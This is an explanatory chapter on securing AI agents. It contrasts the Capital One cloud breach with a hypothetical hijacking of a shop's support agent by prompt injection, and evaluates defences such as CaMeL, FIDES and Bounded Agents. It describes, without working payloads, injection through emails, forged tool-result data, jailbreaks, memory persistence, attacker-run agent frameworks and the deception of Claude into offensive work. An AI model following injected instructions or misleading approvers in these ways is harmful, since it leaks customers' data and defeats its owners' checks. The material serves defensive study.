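Capital One kept credit card applications in storage buckets rented from AWS. On a rented server, it ran a web application firewall, which checks incoming web traffic for attacks. The server could use a role, AWS's counterpart to the service account on the shop's machine. An FBI agent described the intrusion in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), and prosecutors added details in the department's *Superseding Indictment* (2021).

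1. Paige Thompson, a former AWS employee, scanned the public-facing servers of AWS customers for firewalls with a particular mistake in their settings. The mistake let commands from outside reach the server and run there.
2. At Capital One, Thompson's first command obtained credentials for the firewall's role. According to Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), the firewall relayed a request to the metadata service, which returned the credentials.
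3. A second command used the credentials to list the names of more than 700 buckets and folders.
4. A third command copied files from the buckets that the role could read. Prosecutors alleged that the copies went to a server in Thompson's home.

In server-side request forgery, an outsider gets a server to send a request on their behalf. The technique made the firewall a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because the firewall could reach the metadata service and Thompson could not.

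The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to bank figures reported by Krebs on Security (2019). A jury convicted Thompson in 2022.

A firewall doesn't need permission to read credit card applications. In a letter that SecureWorld quotes, AWS blamed the misconfigured firewall and the role's "broader permissions". Two US senators blamed Amazon, arguing in *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, that the company "knew, or should have known" that its service was vulnerable to such requests. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined Capital One $80 million for moving to the cloud without an effective risk assessment (OCC, 2020). Cloud providers and researchers had a similar dispute in 2026 over the default roles of agents on Vertex AI.

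Capital One's logs contained good evidence of the theft. The role did not normally list buckets, but on 22 March 2019 it did so several times in response to requests sent through Tor, which hides where traffic comes from. The bank did not find out until 17 July, 117 days later, when a stranger emailed to say its data seemed to be on GitHub.

### The two attacks side by side

The table compares this breach with the invented theft of 20 orders from the shop.

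| Stage | Capital One | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A request that a misconfigured firewall relayed | An ordinary customer email |
| Execution | The intruder wrote and sent three commands | The model wrote 22 tool calls |
| Credentials | The intruder took the firewall role's credentials | The attacker took none, because the agent's program used its own |
| Movement | From a firewall to storage it had no need to read | From one customer's order to 20 others in the same table |
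| Exit | Copies to the intruder's own server | A message from the shop's own mailbox |
| Traces | Unfamiliar addresses and a command the role never normally used | 20 valid look-ups and one sent email, from the usual account and machine |

In both cases, the system that holds the data receives a valid credential and returns what the account may read. Both accounts can read far more than the request requires. If the shop's attacker could run code on the agent's machine, the attacks would be even more alike, because the attacker could request credentials from the metadata service, as Thompson did.

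Stored secrets also extend an intruder's reach when the victim has no agent. Microsoft's *Storm-2949 turned compromised identity into cloud-wide breach* (2026) describes an intrusion that began with employees' accounts, and @IT's *攻撃者はEntra IDから本番Azureへどう到達した？* (2026) gives the sequence. The attackers posed as IT staff and persuaded employees to approve a login check, then changed the employees' passwords and registered a device of their own. One of the stolen accounts had owner rights over a key vault, a store for passwords and keys. The attackers changed the vault's access settings and took its secrets, which Microsoft believes let them into a live web application they had earlier failed to enter. The same reach calculation applies here, starting from an employee's account.

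Those attackers, like the shop's, mostly used functions the owner had provided for legitimate work. But they had to do many things that were unusual for the accounts they used. They opened a database's firewall to outside connections and later deleted the rule to hide it, and they switched off antivirus software on rented machines. Microsoft's security products raised several alerts. When the attackers tried to add their own credentials to an application's account, they failed because the stolen account lacked permission, so they took over three more employees' accounts.

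The shop's attacker sends an email by the route that the shop opened for customers, so there is no equivalent of the firewall setting that Capital One could have corrected. The attacker also doesn't need to know how the shop's systems work. They can use injected text to instruct the model to find out which tools and files it has and decide what to do with them, whereas Thompson had to know AWS well enough to write each command.

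An attacker who injects instructions into an agent has less control than one who runs commands directly. When Capital One tested Thompson's three commands, they worked, but an injection that succeeds today may fail tomorrow on the same agent because the model's output varies.

A hijacked support agent is also harder to detect than a firewall that lists 700 buckets, because looking up orders is the agent's normal job. An alarm on the number of look-ups per email might catch a theft of 20 orders, but it would probably miss a theft of two.

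### What an investigator needs

Capital One could reconstruct the intrusion from ordinary cloud logs. The logs recorded which role made each request, what it asked for, when, and from which address. The timestamp of one listing command matched a file that Thompson had posted on GitHub. The logs also showed that the role had opened one of the stolen files only once in almost seven months, on the day of the theft.

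The same kind of log at the shop would show that the agent read 20 orders, but not why. To find out why, the shop would also need records from the agent's side.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| All text that reached the model, including emails and tool results | Where the instruction came from |
| Each tool call, with the program's response | Which steps the model chose and which the program refused |
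| The standing instructions, tool descriptions and model version in use | Whether someone had changed the agent |
| Memory files, with a history of changes | Whether the instruction arrived in an earlier session |
| The user or sender, and the token behind each call | Whose authority the agent was using |
| A reference number shared by the tool call and the cloud request | Which look-up belongs to which email |
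| Outgoing messages, requested web addresses and DNS queries | What left, and where it went |

The first record, the list of messages, matters most and is the easiest to lose. It may exist only while the program is working on a task, so restarting the agent or clearing its memory after an incident can destroy it. Rerunning the agent on the same email is a poor substitute because the agent may behave differently. The model's own explanation is also weak evidence, as in the PocketOS case.

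Keeping every record also creates a risk, because the records would contain customers' messages and any password in a file the agent read, making the log store a target. The agent's account should not be able to change or delete the records. In the Drift case, the intruder tried to hide an export by deleting the job.

In November 2026, the FBI advised organisations on intrusions that use stolen credentials. It told them to preserve sign-in logs and other evidence before revoking credentials, without delaying urgent containment, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026). These aims can conflict, because a thief with a working token can keep copying data while the owner copies logs.

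### Stage models and where agents fit

Security teams often divide an intrusion into stages so that they can look for each one. Lockheed Martin, a US defence company, published one such sequence, the cyber kill chain, in 2011. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' aims and methods. The aims are called tactics and include getting in and obtaining credentials.

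*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) uses ATT&CK to organise 470 security advisories, or published notices of flaws, that researchers filed about the OpenClaw agent in two and a half months. Five tactics carry over from ATT&CK: initial access, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. The paper adds a sixth stage between initial access and execution. In this stage, called context manipulation, the attacker corrupts what the model reads so that it produces the output the attacker wants.

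They argue that ATT&CK, the standard model of network intrusions, has no equivalent of this stage because the attacker runs no code and breaks no rule during it. The agent then makes tool calls that the software that enforces its permissions treats as legitimate. MITRE does list prompt injection in ATLAS, its separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

Only 11 of the 470 advisories (2.3%) directly involved the model's context, compared with 121 for the gateway that connects OpenClaw's parts and 119 for its links to messaging services. Many of the flaws were familiar. Thirteen came from identifying senders by a name they could change. On one chat service, a stranger could get past the check by taking the display name of someone the owner trusted. Another flaw let a tool call choose the address that the agent's program connected to, which could make the program send its access token to an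 attacker. Suwansathit and colleagues classify this flaw as server-side request forgery, the method used against Capital One.

However, advisories are a poor measure of how attackers get in, because they cover flaws that developers can fix in code, and a model's tendency to follow injected text isn't one of them. An attacker needs only one of the 11 paths, or an ordinary email containing injected text.

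In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) go further and treat injected text as a kind of malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages with conventional names, but several of these names have a different meaning in a cloud intrusion.

| Stage | In a cloud intrusion | In promptware |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Getting into a system | Getting text into the model's context |
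| Privilege escalation | Gaining more permissions | Jailbreaking the model so that it does what it would refuse |
| Reconnaissance | Studying the target, often before entry | Having the model examine its own tools and data after entry |
| Persistence | Leaving a way back in | Leaving text where the agent will read it again |
| Command and control | Sending orders to a machine under the attacker's control | Having the agent keep fetching new instructions from the internet |
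| Lateral movement | Moving to other systems or accounts | Spreading to other agents, applications or users |
| Actions on objective | Stealing or damaging data | The same, through the agent's tools |

The difference matters most for privilege escalation. A jailbreak gets the model to make requests it would otherwise refuse, using permissions the agent already has. The shop's order table would accept the same requests before and after the jailbreak.

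Brodt and colleagues applied the model to 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The three from 2023 went through two or three stages each, while later ones went through up to five. According to the abstract, at least 21 went through four or more stages. The introduction gives the number as at least 15, but the list of incidents supports the higher number. Most of the 36 are researchers' demonstrations. One exception is from November 2024, when someone persuaded Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000 to them.

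The growing number of stages doesn't necessarily make the attacks more dangerous. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is counted as persistent because the malicious email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, as any email would. Only one of the 36 attacks includes reconnaissance, and two include command and control. Attackers can also skip or merge stages, as Brodt and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the shop theft needs only entry and action if the model would send the orders without a jailbreak.

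The model is more useful for finding places where an attack might continue, such as the agent's memory, which an owner who thinks of prompt injection as a single bad answer might not check. It ends at the point where an attacker uses a hijacked agent to run code on a machine. A conventional intrusion can begin there, and ATT&CK describes the rest.

### When the attacker has the agent

So far, the AI in these attacks has mostly belonged to the victim. In 2026, attackers also used their own agents to break into ordinary systems. The victim of such an intrusion may have no AI, though news reports call both kinds AI attacks.

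The best-known tool is ARTEX, which a developer published in July 2026 for authorised security testing. It connects to a language model of the user's choice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026), the user defines the targets and a model breaks the job into objectives. Planner agents then plan the steps, worker agents carry them out, and a reporter agent describes the results. Microsoft found that ARTEX adds no new attack techniques. The developer withdrew the code in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

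The security company CrowdStrike found that a China-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that a person typing commands typically manages up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX exceeded 1,500. CrowdStrike counted about 140 organisations as compromised, some with only moderate confidence. It confirmed what the attackers did after entry at nine organisations.

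Some of the methods were old. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes how agents at a pharmaceutical company combined two flaws in a login system to reach the cloud metadata service, then escalated their access to an administrator's account. The Capital One attack followed the same route, but here a model sent the commands. At a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a 2022 file of login keys that nobody appeared to have replaced.

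Another group, Storm-0940, went from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access in under three hours in some attacks. It had stolen cloud application credentials from ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT firms. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes and attempts on more than 2,250 customer organisations. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the FBI later said the theft had given access to those 2,250, but Microsoft described only attempts. The security company Huntress saw successful sign-ins at more than 300 organisations.

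It's uncertain how much of this speed came from AI. Huntress thought the sweep through customers, in sorted order and a few seconds apart, looked like a script working from a list. The same group also tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts. All of its more than 151,000 attempts failed, whereas the stolen credentials worked without anyone having to log in.

Google reported a different campaign in September. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) says the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud, then used a coding chatbot to build a team of agents there. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* adds that the attacker planned, built and ran the operation in under six hours and collected thousands of other organisations' credentials. The agents corrected technical problems and changed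 network addresses by themselves, and their requests came from the first victim's legitimate addresses.

Other campaigns were slower or earned nothing. The security company Kaspersky studied attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America in which a person broke in by hand and then installed a program that took orders from a model. Help Net Security reports that taking over the main administrator accounts took another three to four days.

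Check Point read databases that the operators of ten ARTEX installations had accidentally exposed. In one cryptocurrency campaign, agents exchanged 400,791 messages while pursuing 292 objectives without further prompting from the operator, but the campaign made no money. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the agents sometimes took a successful server reply to mean they had stolen something.

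People still direct these attacks. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator gave instructions at decision points. In iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Google's Rohit Nambiar finds no evidence yet of hacking without a human involved. In an earlier campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, its Claude Code agent did 80 to 90% of the work against about 30 targets, and people stepped in at four to six points for each. HSToday's *Chinese State Hackers Weaponized AI to Launch Dozens of Autonomous Cyberattacks* explains that the attackers deceived Claude, the model they were using themselves, by telling it that it was doing authorised testing for a security firm.

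Unlike a hijacked agent, AI-run intrusions leave familiar traces such as failed logins, but defenders have less time to act on them.

### Is this a new kind of attack?

Reco, a security company that sells software for finding and monitoring agents, argues in a contributed article in The Hacker News that a hijacked agent makes obsolete the "kill chain", the usual model of an attack as a series of stages. Conventional attackers have to study a network, move through it and gain permissions, and defenders can catch them at each step. An attacker who hijacks an agent can skip these steps because the agent already has the permissions, information about where data is and a legitimate reason to move it.

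This is a fair description of the shop theft, as long as the attacker wants only what the agent can already reach. An attacker who wants more has to find another credential or account, and so goes through the usual stages of an intrusion. In the Binance theft, the attackers used an internal AI tool but still needed two more computers and a deployment token. Attacks that don't involve an agent can also be short. Thompson needed only three commands, because the firewall's role could already read the data.

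A commentary in SC Media (2026) takes the opposite view, that these are old failures to manage credentials. Its main evidence is a security test in May 2026 in which Google's Gemini model broke into three real companies. In two cases it used a working credential left in a public code repository, and in the third it guessed a password. The commentary also cites the security company GitGuardian, which found that 64% of the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

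But Gemini was the intruder in those cases. They show that an attacker's AI benefits from old mistakes, as the ConnectWise and Greek cases also suggest, but they aren't evidence about agents that strangers hijack with an email. The commentary comes closer to that problem with BragJack, a demonstration in which a malicious browser extension altered the traffic between an AI assistant and the browser it controlled. The writer concludes that the check should be whether this agent, acting for this user, may take this action now.

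One test of the two views is whether the attack would still have worked if the account had held only the permissions its job required. The Capital One theft would have failed, because a firewall doesn't need to read credit card applications. The shop's agent does need to read orders, and any customer might write in, so even a carefully chosen role would let it read the 20 orders the attacker wants.

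The overlap rule would stop the theft, and it addresses a problem Tymshare faced decades ago. With an agent, it is also harder to know who made a request. Thompson's commands came from outside, and Capital One could have blocked them there, whereas the attacker's request reaches the shop's agent in the same list of messages as the manager's.

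## Where can the chain be broken, and how well do the defences work?

The shop can try to stop the theft of 20 orders at any link in the chain. It can make the model less likely to follow the email, refuse the tool calls, narrow the permissions of the identity behind them, limit what the cloud account can open, or block the outgoing message. A defence that blocks attacks usually blocks some legitimate work too, so a test needs to measure both how many attacks still succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

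### Training and filters

Developers train their models to resist injected instructions, so an agent's owner gets one defence without doing anything. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, ran 935 standard injections from AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks, against an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with no added defence, and 0.2% worked. But AgentDojo dates from 2024, and developers have had time to train against attacks like these. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that none of a selection of older test cases worked on a recent model, while 17.5% of newly generated ones did. A score of 0% on the older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a new defence works, since the model alone would score almost the same.

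A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and never with it, but the filter also cut the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks did without a filter.

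Some filters interfere much less with the agent's work. In the tests with newly generated cases, two filters each let 7.5% of attacks through, but the agent completed 40% of its tasks with one and 90% with the other, PromptArmor (which shares its name with the security company). All the percentages in that comparison are multiples of 2.5, which would fit a test of 40 cases, so 7.5% may mean only three attacks.

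A good filter would give the shop a cheap first layer of defence. It would catch crude injections but would probably miss a polite email asking about another customer's order, because nothing in that email looks like an attack.

### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

Another approach is to assume that text can fool a model, and to keep that text away from the model that chooses the actions. CaMeL, a 2025 design, does this with two models, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes.

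1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside content. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. The agent's software runs that program and puts the results of the tool calls into variables. The planning model never sees them.
3. If a step involves reading untrusted text, such as summarising an email, the software gives the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. That model's answer also goes into a variable.
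4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the inputs came from and applies written rules. One rule might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't entitled to read it.

This protects an agent much as parameterised queries protect databases. An instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to a program the planning model has already written. It can still influence the values the program uses, so the rules in the fourth step matter as much as the separation.

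Choi and colleagues tested that gap with forged data instead of hidden instructions. In one example, the body of an email imitates the layout of the mailbox tool's results, so the model treats part of the body as a second email from another sender. The agent continues its user's task, but with false facts. At the shop, a model might treat a stranger's message as one from the manager.

They added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and tried several defences. The table shows those for which they reported both numbers.

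| Defence | How it works | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | The program adds an unpredictable string to each field name, which a forger can't copy | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | Written rules limit the agent's tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Two models, with rules that follow the data | 0% | 36.5% |

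A filter from Meta detected none of the 108 attacks. A second model that checked whether the agent's actions fitted the user's request barely helped, because the actions did fit. Without its rules about data, CaMeL let 25% of attacks through. Its normal rules lowered this only to 23.1%, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a bug that made the software lose track of where a value came from when the quarantined model extracted it. Strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, stopped every attack, but the agent completed less than half as many tasks as with no defence. Results on newly generated cases were similar, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding against CaMeL and the agent completing 27.5% of tasks.

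CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A planted instruction in the applicant database reached the first two agents as untrusted data, and neither followed it. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

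One defence against this sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. On an AgentDojo variant for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. Separating the channels reduced the number of tasks completed, though less so for stronger models. One of the researchers behind this defence also helped design CaMeL.

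### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system developed by Microsoft researchers. It attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label records whether the source is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read the data. The agent works in the usual cycle of model and tools, but the software hides untrusted results from the planning model by storing them in variables. If the planning model needs information from a hidden email, it can query a quarantined model that may answer only in a fixed form, such as yes or no. Once untrusted text enters the planning model's context, the software refuses any further calls with serious consequences.

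On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and three against FIDES, by the benchmark's scoring. Costa and colleagues examined those three by hand and concluded that none was a real violation. Some had changed the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions. When the researchers switched off FIDES's rules and kept its hidden variables, 21 injections succeeded, because the model could still open a variable and read its contents.

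On average across the four simulated environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. The headline claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks compares it with an ordinary agent under similar rules, which completed only 42%. FIDES scored higher with a reasoning model. Its designers ran these tests themselves and marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. A shop would have to decide for itself which fields a stranger can write to, and could miss one.

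### Rules on tool calls

During a trial period, AgentGuardian learns which sequences of tool calls to permit and which inputs are normal for each tool. Abaev and colleagues tested it on a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each application, it learned from 60 harmless runs and was then tested on 40 more harmless runs and 10 misleading ones. Across both, it caught 18 of the 20 misleading runs and refused 8 of the 80 harmless ones (10%). Half of those refusals involved unusually long inputs or slow processing. In another six harmless runs, the model invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools, and AgentGuardian flagged all six.

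Only its designers have reported results, and on so few attacks that the true share it misses could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, at 95% confidence. The trial period also limits how good the rules can be. After ten runs, the pattern for one tool was so loose that it accepted any text. The system would also treat anything an attacker did during the trial as normal.

A2AS (Neelou et al.), a framework whose contributors include staff at Amazon, Google, Meta and Salesforce, proposes five controls but reports no measured results. One is a behaviour certificate, a file that lists the tools, files and commands an agent may use and that code enforces while the agent runs. The other four work through the text that the model receives: integrity codes on each message, tags around outside content, standing warnings about injections, and "codified policies", which are written rules for the model to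 read, such as an instruction never to send email. These rules have the same weakness as the line in the shop's instructions about not sending order data to strangers, because models may comply only partly, as the A2AS paper acknowledges.

Reviewing an add-on such as a skill before installing it does not replace checking its tool calls as they happen. Pirch and colleagues note that a skill usually describes how to reach a goal without fixing the steps, so the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. They conclude that ordinary operating-system techniques could fix many of the flaws they found in four popular agents, but that some of what people want from such agents is insecure by design.

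### Identity limited to a task

The token rules of the Model Context Protocol and the internet standard for token exchange can limit where a token works and record which agent is using it. This helps against a thief with a copied token, but a hijacked agent can get a new token for the right service with every request. The company still has to specify what access the task needs.

Bounded Agents, Muruaga's design for passing authority along a chain of agents, puts a gateway between the agent and everything it calls. At the start of a session, the gateway receives a signed record of the declared task, the permitted resources and actions, the forbidden combinations and a budget. It checks every call against that record and against what the session has already done. If it can't write to its log, it refuses the call.

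Muruaga tested the gateway by assuming that the model had already been taken over. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test inserted the attack's call directly, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would fall for an injection. The success rate of AgentDojo's data-theft attacks fell from 75–100% to 0%. For attacks that deleted things, it fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and for those that altered things, for example by adding calendar entries, it fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the remaining attacks succeeded because the gateway sorts actions into broad classes, so if the user's task involves writing something, the gateway also allows a malicious calendar entry.

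The limits of this method are clearer on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. The gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, which need at least two steps, but 60.4% of the 510 attacks that needed only one permitted action to do harm succeeded. Blocking data theft also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded.

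The agent completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and 13.9 points fewer when the gateway refused them outright. The check took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, not counting network delay. Muruaga, the sole author, ran all the tests, including 24 attack variants written to defeat the design. One variant succeeded, by reading the data in one session and sending it in another.

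### Narrower accounts and isolated machines

In the cloud, the most useful step for most owners is to replace the provider's default account with one of their own, or with a separate identity for each agent, and grant it only the permissions the agent uses. No benchmark measures this, but in the shop's reach calculation, narrowing one role protected 29 buckets and 4 databases. The agent had never needed them, so its normal work didn't suffer.

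An owner can also isolate agents that share a machine, so that one can't read another's credentials. Omega, whose policy engine blocked five kinds of attack in an earlier example, runs many agents inside one virtual machine, and the hardware protects that machine's memory even from the cloud provider. The agents run at the lowest of three privilege levels, below the software that enforces the rules, so a hijacked agent shouldn't be able to read another agent's memory or change the rules.

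Bodea and colleagues haven't fully tested Omega, because their prototype lacked the hardware separation between privilege levels. They estimated the overhead of that separation from another measurement. Without it, each agent turn took on average 7% longer than on ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, which start faster but isolate programs less. Checking a tool call against the rules took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model's response. The comparisons above include no independent test of Omega. Its designers also assume that a component will behave properly once it passes its initial check, so Omega offers little help if someone later takes over an approved tool server.

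Omega would protect the shop's agent from its neighbours, but it wouldn't reduce the permissions of the agent's cloud account. If that account could read all 30 buckets and the rules allowed a tool that opens buckets, the attacker could still read them.

### Limits on what leaves, and approval for what can't be undone

The shop could let the agent's machine connect only to the order table, the mail server and the company that runs the model. This would stop an attacker from sending out order data hidden in a web address or a domain-name lookup. The program that displays drafts to employees runs on a different computer, so it would also have to stop loading outside images.

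The email route has to stay open, so the shop needs a rule about recipients, and FIDES's confidentiality labels offer a precise one. Each order could carry a label listing its customer and the shop's staff as permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result. A message containing two customers' orders is therefore for staff only, and the software would block the agent from sending it to any customer. The same check would block the attacker's email with 20 orders.

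For actions that can't be undone, Muruaga's gateway calculates an impact score:

impact = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × breadth + w₃ × sensitivity

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Breadth is how much of the company's systems the action affects, and the owner chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. For example, the weights might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with approval required for any score above 0.4. A refund with factors of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 would then score 0.54, so a person would have to approve it. Looking up an order, with factors of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, would score 0.13 and go ahead without approval. Each approval can be used only once, for that action with those inputs in that session. Because the score treats each action separately, the gateway also keeps a running budget, which would catch a long series of small refunds.

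Approval protects less if the agent's model writes the explanation the person reads. Choi and colleagues used forged data to make three coding agents treat a malicious software change as a harmless one they had already reviewed. The agents still requested their users' approval before merging it, but the reasoning they displayed made the change look safe. An approval screen for the shop should therefore show facts the program has fetched itself, such as the recipient, the amount and the order's owner, though even then most people approve almost everything.

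### Two of the designs in the shop

Suppose the shop rebuilds its support agent on the FIDES design. The software hides the body of each email from the planning model, which receives only a notice that a message has arrived and the sender's address. The planning model calls the quarantined model to choose from a list (late parcel, return, something else) and to extract an order number. The planning model then looks up that order and sends a reply that the quarantined model has drafted. The hidden request for 20 orders never reaches the planning model, which chooses the tool calls.

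An attacker who gives another customer's order number gets a little further, because looking up an order is a normal step and the number is valid. The reader labels then block the reply, provided the shop has recorded who owns each order.

With Bounded Agents, a customer signs in and clicks on one of their own orders, and the gateway opens a session for that order alone. The usual ban on reading private data and then writing to an outsider would not work here, because the support agent has to do both. Muruaga's design lets the declared task lift such a ban, and limiting the session to one order protects the other customers. The gateway doesn't check the details of a call, so the send-email tool itself would have to fix the recipient.

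The table applies both designs to six attacks. In every case, the agent can pay refunds and its service account keeps its broad role.

| What the attacker does | FIDES | Bounded Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a request for 20 other orders in an email | Blocked | Blocked |
| Gives another customer's order number | Blocked if every order has an owner label | Blocked |
| Lies about their own parcel to get a refund | Not blocked | Not blocked |
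| Gets the agent to promise something false in its reply | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Runs code on the agent's machine and uses the service account | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Uses a copied mailbox token from another computer | Not blocked | Not blocked |

The false refund claim is the hardest to deal with. The customer, order and amount are correct, and the agent has permission to pay. Nothing in the request shows whether the parcel arrived. A human clerk can fall for the same lie, so the shop has to rely on the controls it would use with a clerk, such as a cap on refunds, a check with the delivery company and a review of customers who claim often.

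The last two attacks bypass the agent. To limit them, the shop needs the narrower cloud role and mailbox tokens that work only with a secret key held by the program.

### After a compromise

Stopping the agent ends its tool calls, but tokens an attacker has already copied keep working elsewhere. The owner therefore has to repeat the reach calculation and cut off every identity in the result. If an attacker had run code on the shop's machine, the shop would need to do the following.

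1. Save the agent's messages, memory files and logs where its account can't alter them, as long as this doesn't delay urgent containment. Then stop the program.
2. Remove the service account's roles. Because the provider checks permissions on each request, a copied token becomes useless once the change takes effect, even if it hasn't expired.
3. Revoke the program's access to the mailbox, including the refresh token. An access token that is already in use may work until it expires if the mail service doesn't check for revocation.
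4. Replace the deployment key and search the logs of the 4 databases for anything done with the old one.
5. Look for anything the attacker has added, such as a login key, a new account, a rule that forwards mail or a note in the agent's memory.
6. Restart the agent with a narrower role and a clean memory.

The attackers had added access of their own in both the METR and Binance cases, so replacing stolen credentials isn't enough.

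If the attacker only steered the model through an email, no credential has leaked and the shop needs to do much less. But the shop may not know at first which kind of attack it is facing, and if it wrongly assumes the smaller one, a thief has more time to use a stolen credential. Giving each agent its own identity makes the larger response less disruptive. Where many agents share a platform's default account, removing that account's roles would stop all of them.

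### Government guidance and the case for less autonomy

Government guidance in 2026 has been more specific about recovery than about design. The FBI's advice on stolen credentials sets out when to preserve evidence and when to revoke access, but NIST's draft on agent identity leaves open how to apply least privilege to an agent. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. If so, owners have to limit what a hijacked agent can do, most directly by leaving fewer decisions to it.

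*AutoDojo* grouped banking tasks by how much the user left to the agent, and attacks succeeded more often when the user left more open. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, adaptive attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the request spelled everything out, 23.2% for tasks in between, and 66.7% when the user left the choice of action open. The groups were small, but the other environments generally showed the same order.

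Many tasks don't need an open-ended agent. For example, "Summarise my last three emails and send the summary to a colleague" takes the same steps whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the planner has to see untrusted content before it can choose its next step. The planner could choose its steps without that content in 95% of the office tasks and 90% of the travel tasks, but in only a little over half of the banking and Slack tasks.

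Strict limits make agents less useful, because companies buy them for jobs that nobody can plan in advance. A customer may write about two late parcels, a wrong address and a return in one email, which a fixed program couldn't handle. Benchmarks exaggerate this loss because they count every blocked task as a failure, even though a shop can pass such an email to an employee. If a shop receives 1,000 emails a day, a strictly limited agent handles half of them, and an employee spends three minutes on each of the rest, that is 25 hours of work a day, or about three full-time staff. The shop could reduce this work by starting the agent on questions about late parcels, where the steps are always the same, and adding other tasks only after working out what a hijacked agent could do with them.
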